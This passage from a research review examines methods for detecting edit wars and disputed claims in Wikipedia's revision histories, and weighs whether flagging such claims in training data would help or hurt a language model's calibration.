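M has one advantage that the accuracy figures don't measure. Sepehri Rad and Barbosa took 50 controversial articles, removed their most edited sections one at a time, and recalculated the scores. Removing part of an article shouldn't make the rest more controversial, and M was the only one of the four methods tested whose score fell at every step. The structure classifier's score rose at first. This makes M a better starting point for finding which sections caused the controversy, though it would still identify a section rather than a sentence. Zhang (2025), in *Decoding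 revision mechanisms in Wikipedia*, criticises quantitative research for relying on data about whole articles, and analyses revisions sentence by sentence instead.

The test set probably makes all the methods look better than they would be in practice. Articles on the editors' list are well-known cases, and the peaceful articles had to be free of any sign of dispute. A real corpus contains many articles in between, where two or three people once had a short argument that no one else noticed.

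### The same subjects in other languages

If people fight over a subject in several languages, the fight is less likely to be the work of a few stubborn individuals. In a 2014 chapter, Yasseri and colleagues compared the 100 articles with the highest M in each of ten language editions of Wikipedia. Politics accounted for 25% of these articles, geographical places for 17% and religion for 15%. Israel, Adolf Hitler, the Holocaust and God ranked high in all three language groups that the researchers compared.

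Most disputes were specific to one language edition. Only two articles, on Jesus and on homeopathy, appeared in the lists of most disputed articles for English, German, French and Spanish alike. Of the 100 English articles, 67 appeared in none of the other three lists. Five of the ten most disputed Spanish articles were about football clubs. In English, a list of World Wrestling Entertainment employees came fourth, ahead of global warming. The company's staff changes often, so many of those reverts may have been about who had left and when, which would reflect changing facts rather than a contested claim.

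A developer could flag only the articles that score highly in at least two languages. That would remove the articles about wrestlers, and perhaps some about football clubs, but it would also remove real disputes that matter in only one country. The Hungarian list, for example, is mostly about Hungarian politics. It seems more useful to flag articles that score highly in any language, and to trust a flag more when the article scores highly in several.

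### What talk pages add

A long talk page may be a sign of an argument. In the English Wikipedia, Yasseri and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.54 between talk page length and M. The correlation between talk page length and article length was weaker, at 0.26.

But editors also write long talk pages when they get on well. Sepehri Rad and Barbosa note that featured articles, which are among Wikipedia's best, often have long discussions about coverage and style. In their test, a short talk page was a fairly good sign that an article was undisputed, but flagging articles with long talk pages caught only 42% of the disputed ones.

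The signal also varies by language. According to Yasseri and colleagues, Hungarian editors tend to fight in the article and hardly discuss it. The Spanish edition has the longest talk pages relative to its articles, but the conversations there are generally more cooperative. A cutoff for talk-page length that works in English would therefore flag too many Spanish articles and too few Hungarian ones.

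Even in English, talk pages may not improve detection much once a program has the article's own history. Kittur's method relied heavily on talk pages. Sepehri Rad and Barbosa also tried a later method that used only the article's revision history, with some new statistics, and it was slightly more accurate. The two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of talk pages, but it suggests that a developer who can't process them loses little accuracy when flagging whole articles.

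Talk pages show what editors are arguing about. The reverts to Maren's article show that two people disagree, but it takes the talk page to learn that they disagree about where she was born and that one of them trusts a parish register. A request for comment is even more useful, because the editor who opens one has to state the disputed question. However, many requests concern titles or layout, and most small disputes never get that far. WikiConv, a corpus of talk-page conversations reconstructed from their edit history, and WikiDisputes, a corpus of talk-page disagreements, save researchers much of the work of extracting this material.

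The outcome of a discussion is a less reliable guide than its subject. After reading talk pages and studying who replied to whom, Yasseri and colleagues concluded that debates are rarely settled on their merits. They usually end because someone intervenes from outside, one side has greater numbers, or everyone is exhausted. If discussion on the talk page about Maren stops with Riga in the article, the memoir reader may have accepted the register or may just have given up.

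### Dispute tags as a signal and as an answer key

Dispute tags come directly from people who think something is wrong with an article, so they should be a strong signal. Of the 30 articles with the most tags in each language, all 30 were controversial in English, 24 in Hungarian and 25 in Persian. Sumi and colleagues also looked at articles where tags and M disagreed. Those with few tags and a high M mostly seemed to be real disputes that nobody had tagged, and articles with many tags and a low M were very rare.

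Tags also differ in how serious a conflict they suggest, and there are many of them. Sepehri Rad and Barbosa counted at least 16 templates that explicitly mention controversy or dispute, whereas Kittur's group had used one kind of tag and Vuong's group six. Editors sometimes fight over the tag itself, with one side adding it and the other removing it.

This matters for the early research because both groups treated the number of tags as the true level of controversy and judged their methods by how well they reproduced that number. Suppose a detector picks out the English article on euthanasia, which had no such tag despite a severe edit war. That would count as a mistake, and a worse detector that overlooked the article would score higher. A program trained on tags learns which articles editors tend to tag. If a developer also used tags as an input, the results would look excellent but wouldn't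 show that the program could find disputed articles.

Later tests only partly avoid this problem. Wikipedia's editors also compiled the list of controversial subjects that Sepehri Rad and Barbosa used, although many articles on it have never had a tag. Sumi and colleagues used human judges, but they had already adjusted M to fit similar judgements by repeatedly checking articles with very high and very low scores. The tests suggest that M and the better classifiers find articles that people recognise as controversial, but none measures how many disputed facts these methods miss in quiet articles.

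Reading the text could fill some of that gap. Sepehri Rad and Barbosa point out that an editor may change only "most scholars believe" to "some scholars believe". That is a real disagreement about the evidence, but a program that counts reverts or deleted words can't distinguish it from any other small edit. In 2012 they could only suggest language analysis as future work. A language model can now compare the two wordings, read the talk page and classify the exchange as vandalism, a correction or a dispute.

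Some evidence suggests that this kind of sorting is practical. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to classify 34,073 questions that newcomers had left on mentors' talk pages. They measured agreement on 121 held-out questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The model's agreement with each of two human annotators ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 across five categories, compared with 0.77 to 0.91 between the two annotators. It did worst on questions about rules and norms. These questions were short, but disputes can run to thousands of words and depend on sources the model hasn't seen, so agreement on disputes may well be lower.

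A language model's judgments also depend on its training text. If that text names only Riga, the model might misclassify the memoir reader as a vandal and leave the claim unflagged, which is the error a flag should prevent. A test would need a sample of exchanges labelled by hand by people who know the subjects, including many from small articles like Maren's.

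## From a disputed article to a disputed claim

A high controversy score applies to a whole article, including the sentences that nobody disputes. To flag a single claim, a program has to find the words that editors kept changing. Because Wikipedia makes up so little of a typical training corpus, the program should also detect the same claim on web pages that have no edit history.

### Following the links

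Wikipedia's editors link mentions of important people, places and ideas to the articles about them, so each link can serve as a label for a topic. *Societal Controversies in Wikipedia Articles* (Borra, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2015) scores each link by how often editors changed the sentences that contain it. The paper's tool, Contropedia, displays the results.

The program first removes edits that say little about disagreement. If one person makes several edits in a row, it keeps only the last. It then discards an edit and its revert as vandalism in any of these cases:

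- The person who reverted the edit used the word "vandal" in the comment.
- A known anti-vandalism bot made the revert.
- The edit came from an unregistered user, and someone reverted it within 60 seconds.
- Wikipedia's automatic summary shows that the edit blanked the page or replaced it with unrelated text, such as curse words.

These rules are simple to apply, but they can also remove real disputes. An angry editor may call an opponent a vandal. If the memoir reader had changed Ilse Maren's birthplace without logging in, and the first editor had reverted it within a minute, the program would have ignored both edits.

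The program also ignores edits that only add text, since an addition needn't contradict anything. Each remaining changed sentence is worth one point, which its links share equally:

c(k) = Σ 1 / w(s)

Here c(k) is the score of link k, the sum covers every changed sentence s that contains the link, and w(s) is the number of links in that sentence. For example, one edit to the article on global warming changed a sentence that linked to both a list of scientists who opposed the mainstream assessment and the article on scientific consensus. Another edit changed a sentence that linked only to the list. From these two edits, the list gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 points, and scientific consensus gets 0.5.

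The editors were arguing about whether the dissenters were a "small minority" of climate scientists. The link to the list happened to be in the same sentence, so its score identifies the topic of the dispute but not the disputed claim. In Contropedia, a user can click the link to see the edits and the editors' comments. A program preparing training data would have to read and interpret them itself.

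Contropedia also shows when each topic was in dispute, which would help a developer remove outdated flags. In the article on the Fukushima nuclear disaster, editors first disagreed about radiation measurements and the comparison with Chernobyl. Two years later, they disagreed about health effects.

The evidence for Contropedia comes from case studies in which social researchers found it useful, not from a test of its accuracy. The method would also miss a disputed number or date that has no link near it.

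### Following the substitutions

Bykau (2013), in *Exploiting the Volatile Nature of Data and Information in Evolving Repositories*, looked for words that editors replace with one another. One group of editors wrote that Caesar salad was named after Julius Caesar, and another that it was named after the restaurateur Caesar Cardini. Each side swapped one name for the other. The method finds such exchanges in five steps:

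1. Compare each revision with the next, and find places where some words disappear and others take their place. Ignore substitutions that involve more than a few words (five by default), because most of these are vandalism.
2. Discard any substitution that only one person has made.
3. Group the remaining substitutions by the words around them, using eight words on each side by default.
4. Merge groups that contain the same substitutions, in case editors had the same argument in several parts of the article.
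5. Rank the groups by their number of edits, their number of editors or how long they lasted.

The program needs the third step because the same substitution can mean different things. Replacing "Polish" with "French" might change a person's nationality in one sentence and the language of a manuscript in another. To compare two contexts, the program divides the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words that appear in either one.

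Suppose Maren's article reads "Ilse Maren was born in Riga. She studied", and the program uses two words on each side as context. The context of "Riga" is "born", "in", "She" and "studied". If someone changes "studied" to "trained", the old and new contexts share three of five distinct words, an overlap of 0.6. With eight words on each side, all different, the same change would leave 15 shared words out of 17, or 0.88. A wider context is therefore less affected by a single change, but it is also more likely to include other words that editors are changing. *Identifying fine grained controversy in wikipedia edits of an article* (Rasheed, 2019) later compared contexts using word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words of similar meaning. This should make "studied" and "trained" count as nearly the same.

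Bykau's method can also treat an article as a sequence of links and ignore the other words. When applied this way to the article about the composer Frédéric Chopin, it found that editors had repeatedly changed his date of birth between 22 February and 1 March. A flag should mark this kind of claim. But the program split the dispute into two groups, and it also reported arguments over the main painting of Chopin and the spelling of his name. A developer would have to remove those two arguments before flagging any facts.

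*Fine-grained controversy detection in Wikipedia* (Bykau, Korn and colleagues, 2015) reports that its method had better precision and recall than simpler ones and found some disputes that nobody had listed before. Precision is the share of flagged disputes that are real, and recall is the share of real disputes that the method flags. The dissertation measured recall on known disputes from Wikipedia's list of its "lamest edit wars", such as the one over Freddie Mercury's ancestry. Disputes have to be notorious to get on that list, so good recall there doesn't mean that the method would find a small dispute like Maren's.

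### Following every word

The WikiWho algorithm follows each word through an article's history. It records the revision in which the word first appeared and every revision that removed or restored it. To recognise a restored word, it first looks for whole paragraphs and sentences that match earlier ones, and compares individual words only where it finds no match. Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta (2017) used it in *TokTrack* to trace 13.5 billion words and punctuation marks in the English Wikipedia up to October 2016. In an earlier test, WikiWho attributed about 95% of words to the right contributor.

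Word tracking catches reverts that comparing hashes misses. Flöck and colleagues found that 14.8% of revisions completely undid an earlier one, whereas the hash method found only 8.9%. Word tracking also detects partial reverts. But about half of all revisions partly undo an earlier one, and many of these are minor corrections, so a partial revert on its own is very weak evidence of a dispute.

Flöck and colleagues measured conflict by counting how often editors had removed or restored each word. They excluded the first removal, which may be an undisputed correction, and editors' reversals of their own changes. By this measure, "Dumbledore" and "Voldemort" were among the 15 most contested of the more common words in the English Wikipedia. Yet the articles where these names were most contested ranked, on average, only about 6,500th for conflict. A developer who looked only at the most contested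 articles would probably have missed these disputes.

The same measure can also pick out words that nobody was arguing about. In the article on the 2016 Brexit referendum, the ten most contested words included "newsletter", "outlines", "massive" and a number from a web address. Seven of the ten had identical scores, which suggests that the same edits removed and restored them together, as happens when a vandal blanks a page and someone repairs it. A developer would do better to apply Contropedia's vandalism rules and Bykau's limit on length before counting words.

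*WPTokens* tracks whole sentences in the French Wikipedia, along with elements such as links and references. When an editor changes part of a sentence, the dataset treats the result as a new version of the same sentence if enough of the characters match. Tracking sentences is convenient for flagging because a sentence is much closer to a claim than a single word is. But the dataset leaves out reverting and reverted revisions, which are 9% of the total, and a developer looking for disputes would have to put them back.

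### One swapped word in five revisions

The edit war over Maren's birthplace shows how much these choices matter. The opening sentence of her article names Riga in revisions 1, 3 and 5, all by the first editor, and Tartu in revisions 2 and 4, both by the memoir reader. Suppose both editors have accounts, both town names are links, neither editor mentions vandalism and nothing else changes.

| Method | What it would record |
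|---|---|
| Controversy score M | Zero, because there is only one pair of opponents |
| Contropedia | 2 points for Riga and 2 for Tartu |
| Bykau's method, default settings | Nothing |
| WikiWho | Riga: added in revision 1, removed in 2 and 4, restored in 3 and 5. Tartu: added in 2, removed in 3 and 5, restored in 4 |
| *WPTokens* | Three reverting revisions, but no change to the sentence |

Bykau's method finds nothing because only the memoir reader ever replaced Riga with Tartu, and only the first editor ever replaced Tartu with Riga. If a third editor restored Riga once, that substitution would have two supporters and the method would keep it. A developer could also lower the minimum to one person, but the results would then include many personal whims.

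WikiWho gives the fullest account. Riga has a conflict score of 3 and Tartu a score of 2, not counting the first removal. But Flöck and colleagues calculated scores only for words still in the article, so their published figures would include Riga and omit Tartu. A developer would have to take Tartu from the separate file of deleted words.

If the edit war had stopped at revision 4, the sentence would read "Tartu" in the article but still "Riga" in the dataset, because *WPTokens* leaves out reverts. If a third person later corrected a comma elsewhere in the article, the dataset would compare that revision with revision 1 and record that person as the one who changed Riga to Tartu.

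### From changed words to a claim

To turn a pair of swapped words into a claim, the program has to identify the question they answer. In this case, Riga and Tartu are rival answers to the question of where Maren was born. DYNAMICQA similarly turns contested word pairs into questions. The program also has to ignore changes of spelling and style.

*Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) describes how researchers prepare revisions for this kind of analysis. They divide each version into units such as sentences, match each unit to its earlier version, and find the words that changed. Mistakes in the early steps carry through to the later ones. For instance, if the program matches a sentence about Maren's birthplace to an old sentence about where she died, it will report a dispute that never happened.

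Language models can do some of the interpretation. *WIKISTAR* (Ehrlich, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) used them to classify edits to scientific articles section by section, because a single sentence often lacks the context needed to judge what an edit changed. One category, "change in scientific narrative", requires a judgment similar to deciding whether a claim is contested. GPT-5.4 was right in only 54% of the cases where it used this label, and it found 70% of the edits that deserved it. The human annotators also agreed less often about this label than about most others, so part of the problem is that the category is vague. Newer models would probably do better.

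The test set contained a higher share of scientific edits than a normal article history. Ehrlich and colleagues consider this a harder test, since routine edits are easier to classify. That may be true of the overall score, but precision on a rare category could still fall in a full history. The article on artificial intelligence alone has more than 18,000 section edits, most of them routine, and the classifier could wrongly flag any of the routine ones.

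### Pages without an edit history

Most pages in a training corpus have no public edit history. One solution is to keep a list of disputed claims and look for them in those pages. Dispute Finder, which Ennals, Trushkowsky and Agosta presented in 2010, alerted people to disputed claims on the web pages they were reading. According to Dori-Hacohen and Allan's *Automated Controversy Detection on the Web*, it relied on disputes that people had entered by hand or that the system had built up from a starting set. Wikipedia's edit histories could supply a much longer list.

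Finding disputed claims in training data is harder than listing them. A program searching for "Ilse Maren was born in Riga" should also find "the Riga-born sculptor" and "Maren, a native of the Latvian capital". It should ignore sentences about a different Ilse Maren, and it should probably leave "Some sources give Riga as her birthplace" unflagged, since that sentence already expresses doubt.

Dori-Hacohen and Allan avoided claim matching by judging whole pages. Their program takes the ten most frequent words on a web page, leaving out common ones such as "the", and uses them to search Wikipedia. It then scores each article it finds for controversy and combines the scores. If the articles closest to a page are controversial, the page probably is too.

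They compared three scores for the Wikipedia articles: M, a formula based on Kittur's page statistics, and the presence of a dispute tag on the talk page. The tags were of little use because only 0.03% of articles had one. The researchers used 377 web pages that people had labelled, 123 of them (32.6%) as controversial. They chose their settings on 248 pages and tested them on the other 129.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
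|---|---|---|---|
| Highest M among the eight nearest articles | 72% | 63% | 63% |
| Best earlier version, with people judging the Wikipedia articles | 73% | 69% | 51% |
| Calling every page uncontroversial | 62% | – | 0% |
| Calling every page controversial | 38% | 38% | 100% |

A gain of ten percentage points over calling every page uncontroversial is real but modest. A more informative result is that replacing M with people's opinions of the Wikipedia articles made almost no difference to accuracy, so a better controversy score might not help much either. The remaining errors may come mostly from choosing the wrong articles, or from assuming that a page is as controversial as the articles nearest to it.

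The search for articles was unreliable. Dori-Hacohen and Allan scored the search for each page as 1 divided by the position of the best match in the results, or zero if there was no good match. The average was 0.54, where 1 would mean the best article always came first and 0.5 would mean it always came second. Jang and Allan, in *Improving Automated Controversy Detection on the Web*, consider relying on a single search query one of the method's two main weaknesses.

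The program also needed a very high cutoff. With the settings in the table, it classified a page as controversial only if one of the eight articles had an M of at least 2.85 million, whereas the usual cutoff for a controversial article is 1,000. A high cutoff makes sense when a single article can decide the result, because one of the eight may be bitterly disputed but have little to do with the page.

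In *Improved and Robust Controversy Detection in General Web Pages Using Semantic Approaches*, Linmans, van de Velde and Kanoulas (2018) argue for training neural networks to recognise controversy from the meaning of a page's text, without linking the page to Wikipedia. This could cover subjects that Wikipedia doesn't, but it seems less suitable for disputed facts. A web page that simply says "Maren was born in Riga" doesn't sound controversial, and the edit history is useful because it contains the objection that the page leaves out.

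### Where the errors multiply

Processing Wikipedia's history is easier than checking a training corpus for contested claims. The English edition took up about 12 terabytes in 2016, and Flöck and colleagues processed its 451 million revisions in about 25 days on one server with 20 processor cores. A training corpus is much larger. The 5.93 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 mix would make about 240 billion sentences at 25 tokens each, and a program would have to compare every sentence with the list of contested claims.

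To flag a sentence on another website, the program must find the dispute in Wikipedia's history, state the claim correctly, recognise it in different words, and check that both texts are about the same person. If each step succeeds in 90% of cases and the failures are independent, the whole process succeeds in about 66% of cases (0.9⁴).

False alarms are a bigger problem because contested claims are rare. Suppose 1% of claims are contested. A detector flags 90% of the contested claims (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the others alone (its specificity). Out of 10,000 claims:

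- 100 are contested, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are not contested, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, or 495.

The detector raises 585 alarms, of which 90 are right, or about 15%. In general, if p is the share of claims that are contested:

precision = p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

Catching every contested claim would raise the precision to only 17%. Raising the specificity to 99.5% would bring the precision to about 65%, so a developer should work mainly on avoiding false alarms.

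This calculation also applies to Dori-Hacohen and Allan's result. Their figures imply that the program found about 31 of the 49 controversial test pages and wrongly flagged about 18 of the other 80. If only 1% of the pages in a corpus were controversial and the error rates stayed the same, only about 3% of the flagged pages would actually be controversial.

One remedy is to score articles first and look for disputed claims only in those with high scores. If 10% of the claims in those articles were contested, 67% of the alarms from the detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be correct. But the detector might make more mistakes there, since editors fighting over one sentence often change the sentences around it too. Maren's article, with an M of zero, would never be checked for disputed claims.

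Flagging only Wikipedia's sentences would avoid errors in matching claims across websites, but it would miss every other page that gives Maren's birthplace as Riga.

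## When editing conflict and real doubt come apart

Suppose a program could find every sentence that Wikipedia's editors fight over, with no false alarms. A developer would still have to decide whether a fight means that the claim is uncertain. Editors fight over claims that no specialist doubts, and they leave some doubtful claims alone. There are real examples of all four combinations:

| | The evidence leaves real doubt | The evidence settles the matter |
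|---|---|---|
| Editors fight over it | Whether Frédéric Chopin was born on 22 February or 1 March | Whether species evolve |
| Editors leave it alone | Whether the oldest readable Egyptian sentence dates from the 28th or the 27th century BC | Whether the Earth goes around the Sun |

A flag based on reverts would work for Chopin's birthday, where the baptismal record gives one date and his family used another. It would also correctly leave claims about the Earth's orbit unflagged. But it would train a model to treat evolution as doubtful, and it would miss the Egyptian sentence. An article can also be wrong about a settled matter without anyone objecting, in which case the text needs a correction rather than a flag.

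### Fought over but settled

Wilson and Likens (2015), in *Content Volatility of Scientific Topics in Wikipedia*, compared the histories of seven science articles from June 2003 to July 2012. They considered three topics (acid rain, global warming and evolution) politically but not scientifically controversial, and the other four uncontroversial. The first three columns of figures are theirs, and the last is edits divided by views.

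| Article | Edits per day | Words changed per day with an edit | Views per day | Edits per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 1.9 | 110.9 | 15,549 | 0.12 |
| Evolution | 1.3 | 142.3 | 6,260 | 0.21 |
| Acid rain | 0.5 | 36.2 | 2,954 | 0.17 |
| General relativity | 0.4 | 19.7 | 2,060 | 0.19 |
| Continental drift | 0.3 | 23.6 | 1,335 | 0.22 |
| Heliocentrism | 0.3 | 25.2 | 1,026 | 0.29 |
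| Standard model (particle physics) | 0.2 | 9.4 | 1,202 | 0.17 |

The three political subjects had more edits and larger changes than the other four. They also had more readers, and Wilson and Likens accept that this makes it hard to say what caused the difference. Global warming had the fewest edits per 1,000 views of the seven. That comparison is rough, because the edit figures are geometric means, which give less weight to days of heavy editing, and the view counts start only in 2008. Still, it suggests that popularity explains much of the gap.

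The study counted edits rather than reverts, so it measures how often people edited the articles and only indirectly how much they fought over them. Its examples from the acid rain article are mostly vandalism, such as a definition of acid rain as "the deposition of wet poo and cats". But one vandal changed a sentence about health to say the acid was "too concentrated" instead of "too dilute". If several people made edits like this, a program that looks for short substitutions could easily mistake them for a dispute between chemists.

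Critics said the study claimed too much. In a statement that appears in Cary Institute's *What Wikipedia edits can tell us about the politicization of science*, the Wikimedia Foundation's Juliet Barbara objected that the study had not linked frequent edits to inaccuracy. In Stoat's *Content Volatility of Scientific Topics in Wikipedia* (2015), a blog post named after the study, William Connolley, a Wikipedia editor with long experience of these subjects, reviewed a recent month of edits to the global warming article. Connolley found a bot's formatting fix, the removal of a promotional link, vandalism that lasted eight minutes, and a lot of tidying. The review took less than five minutes. That month came three years after the study's data end, so it doesn't show that the earlier years were equally calm.

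Wilson largely agreed with the first objection. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2015), he replied that the paper did not link frequent editing directly to lower accuracy, and he called its results almost tautological ("debated topics are debated"). Neither side disputed the important point for a developer, that heavy editing of the article on evolution is not evidence for or against evolution.

Editing can also continue after a political dispute is settled. The United States settled its main policy fight over acid rain with a law in 1990, yet more than a decade later the acid rain article still had more edits than the four uncontroversial ones. The text can stay accurate while people attack it. *A diachronic perspective on citation latency in Wikipedia articles on CRISPR/Cas-9* cites a case study by Estevez and Cukierman, who found that Wikipedia's coverage of climate science tends to reflect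 the scientific consensus.

Disputes over names are a simpler case. Editors of the Gdańsk article fought largely over when to use the city's German name, Danzig, and editors of the Chopin article fought over the spelling of his name as well as his birthday. Nobody in the arguments over names was unsure which city or composer the article meant.

### Quiet but doubtful

Finding doubt that editors haven't noticed requires a different method. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for facts in the English Wikipedia that contradict other facts there. Their system, CLAIRE, checks one short statement at a time:

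1. A language model searches Wikipedia for passages that bear on the statement.
2. If two people or things share a name, it gathers more context to tell them apart. It can also ask for an explanation of an unfamiliar term.
3. It judges whether any passage contradicts the statement, and searches again if it needs more evidence.
4. It gives the statement an inconsistency score between 0 and 1, which helps people decide what to check first.

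Semnani and colleagues took 700 facts at random from a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 as potentially inconsistent, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The researchers treat this as a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

About half of CLAIRE's alarms were therefore right, so people still need to check them. For a harder test, the researchers selected 955 facts from important articles so as to include many contradictions. CLAIRE classified 69.3% of the facts correctly in the half kept for testing, compared with 59.0% for calling every fact consistent. It would score a randomly chosen contradictory fact higher than a randomly chosen consistent one about 75% of the time. These results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models would probably do better.

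Most of the contradictions look like mistakes, not disagreements between informed people. Over half concern numbers, and 23% involve numbers that differ by one. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave the age of his colleague Lúcio Costa as 29 in 1936, but Costa's article gave a birth date that made him 34. The Egyptian sentence is a better example of real doubt. One article dates it to the 28th century BC, another to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th, and a third allows either century.

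Semnani and colleagues also give what they describe as inconsistency rates by subject, such as 17.7% for history and 5.6% for mathematics. These are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 3.3%, since even the lowest figure they quote is well above it. The figures may instead be each subject's share of the suspect claims, in which case they wouldn't show that history articles are less reliable.

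The study didn't look at edit histories, so it doesn't prove that editors never argued over these contradictions. But people who edit Niemeyer's article may never read Costa's, and large edit wars affect only about 1% of articles, so most of the contradictions probably never caused a dispute. A researcher could easily check this by using the public edit histories to count how often editors reverted the sentences behind the dataset's 331 contradictory facts and 624 consistent ones. If both groups were reverted about equally often, a flag based on reverts would be nearly useless for finding this kind of error.

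### When one side wins

An article can also show little editing conflict because one side has driven the other away. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) draws on interviews with people from the Croatian and Serbian Wikipedias. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. When other editors objected, the group reverted their edits and banned or blocked them.

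Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist government during the Second World War. Versions of Croatian Wikipedia's article on it from 2017 to 2020 called it a "collection and labor camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. A 2021 Wikimedia Foundation assessment of the Croatian edition concluded that the group seemed to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

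This edition would have given a model trained mainly on it good grounds for high confidence in a falsehood. Editors had warned of far-right propaganda outside the articles, in a 2013 request for comment on Wikimedia's central site, seven years before the group lost control. A developer who read such complaints could have lowered the weight of the whole edition without examining any reverts.

Comparing language editions would also have exposed the Jasenovac article, since four large editions agreed with one another and not with the Croatian one. The comparison is harder to interpret when every edition differs. Kharazian and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Rogers compared articles about the 1995 killings at Srebrenica. The Dutch article focused on the town's fall, the English one on the massacre that followed, and the Croatian and Bosnian ones described a genocide. Some of these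 differences are about emphasis or naming, and a program that looked only for disagreement would treat them all alike.

The English Wikipedia is much harder for a small group to control, but a small group can still influence it. For *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, Grabowski and Klein (2023) examined 25 articles and nearly 300 discussion and administrative pages, and interviewed editors. They argue that a handful of committed editors promoted a nationalist account of the Holocaust in Poland. In their view, the articles exaggerate how much Poles did to save Jews and minimize Polish antisemitism, despite other editors' efforts to correct them.

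The replies disagree about how much of this was deliberate:

- In a research newsletter by TeBlunthuis, Konieczny and Bayer (2023), TeBlunthuis reviewed the essay and called its account of systematically misleading articles an important contribution.
- Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel that rules on serious disputes between editors, opened a case in response. Bri (2023), in *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"*, reports that it judged only the editors' conduct and made no ruling on the history. It banned three editors from the topic, according to The Forward's *Wikipedia disciplines editors in Holocaust distortion dispute*.
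- Konieczny (2025), in *Fake news, an internet troll, and a conspiracy theory*, accepts that Wikipedia's coverage of the Holocaust contains errors. But Konieczny, who also edits Wikipedia, finds no convincing evidence that most of them are intentional or that the editors named in the essay are responsible.

Disputes over these articles filled talk pages and reached arbitration, so a flag based on reverts might well have marked some of them. But if Grabowski and Klein are right, historians had largely settled the main points and the articles misstated them, so the flag would have wrongly taught a model to treat those points as uncertain. A model that became less sure of the distorted version would improve a little, but one that became equally unsure of both versions would still be far from the evidence. Grabowski and Klein say that quantitative studies of Wikipedia cannot identify its distortions,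 because that requires comparing the articles with scholarship.

### Four kinds of dispute

The word "contested" covers several kinds of argument, and they call for different answers.

| What editors disagree about | Example | A well-calibrated answer |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Whether Ilse Maren was born in Riga or Tartu | Gives both towns and the evidence, with as much confidence in each as the evidence supports |
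| A name | Whether to write Gdańsk or Danzig | Is certain which city is meant, and mentions the other name where it helps |
| A value | Whether euthanasia should be legal | Sets out the main positions, but stays confident about facts such as where it is legal |
| Emphasis | How much of an article on acid rain should go to people who doubt the science | Gives each fact the confidence it deserves, and gives each position space in proportion to its support |

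Calibration in the strict sense applies only to the first kind of dispute, where an answer can turn out right or wrong. For a dispute over values, a model can instead report how opinion is divided, as Agrawal and colleagues suggest. Disputes about emphasis are the easiest to mishandle, because every sentence in an unbalanced article may be true.

One argument often involves two kinds of dispute. When editors of the global warming article fought over whether dissenting scientists were a "small minority", they disagreed about how many scientists dissented and how seriously readers should take them. The first question has a factual answer, so a model should be able to give it confidently, however it handles the second.

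Some of CLAIRE's false alarms come from confusing these categories. It flagged the Japanese album title "DoriMusu 1" and its English equivalent, "Dreams 1", as contradictory, although both name the same album. Semnani and colleagues also found that it sometimes flagged a difference between people's beliefs as a contradiction about the facts. A program that reads edit histories will have the same problem, and the editors' angry comments may make a dispute over a name look more serious than one over a fact.

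A Wikipedia editor proposed a way to study this in a comment on *Politically controversial science; "Wikipedia hates women"* (2015), an article in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. Researchers would compare subjects that are controversial politically but not scientifically with subjects that are controversial only scientifically, in both ways, or for another reason, such as a lawsuit. The groups might differ in the number of reverts, the kinds of sources, or the ratio of edits to talk-page posts. If political quarrels had a recognisable pattern, a program could discount them. The editor knew of no data on the question at the time.

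### False balance

False balance means presenting a weak position as though it had as much support as a strong one. The Croatian article on Jasenovac did this by giving historians' accounts of the number of victims the same weight as the much lower estimates of known denialists. A flag could have a similar effect, even if the text stays the same, by leading a model to treat evolution and Maren's birthplace as equally uncertain.

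Suppose a developer flags 100 claims, of which 70 are settled and 30 are really uncertain. A model answers questions about the settled claims correctly 99% of the time and questions about the uncertain ones 60% of the time. If the model set its confidence by the flag alone, it would settle on the average for the whole group:

0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 60% = 87.3%

The model would then be about 12 percentage points underconfident about evolution and 27 points overconfident about Maren, yet its expected calibration error across the flagged claims would still be zero. A real model is also trained on a great deal of text about evolution, so the damage would probably be smaller. The damage could be worse for settled claims about obscure subjects, where the model has little other text to learn from.

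Developers don't have to rely on reverts alone. They could also check whether expert sources disagree, or classify each dispute and flag only those about facts. Each method would help with some of the cases above. Checking sources should remove the flag on evolution, since biologists don't disagree about whether species evolve. It might not remove the flag on Gdańsk, since historians use both names, but classifying the dispute would.

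Suppose these checks removed 60 of the 70 settled claims and kept all 30 uncertain ones. The average accuracy of flagged claims would fall to about 70%, so the model would be only 10 points overconfident about Maren. But it would be 29 points underconfident about the ten remaining settled claims. The more reliable a flag becomes, the more weight a model should give it, so each remaining mistake does more harm. Developers should therefore check flags on important scientific and historical claims by hand, even after the filters seem to work well.

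Deciding which sources count as expert is difficult. *Citation needed*, a study of Wikipedia during the first wave of COVID-19, gave articles a "scientific score". Some new articles about the pandemic scored low, and the study suggests that their sources might improve as more research appeared. A low score may therefore mean only that a subject is new. Credentials can also mislead. Grabowski and Klein describe Poland's state history institute as having over 400 employees with doctorates and "a clear agenda of clearing Poland's reputation". A program that counted qualified authors would give that institute a lot of weight.

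Expert sources wouldn't help with Maren, because no specialist has written about her. The same is true of many small factual disputes, and it is in these that the edit history adds most to what a model could learn elsewhere.

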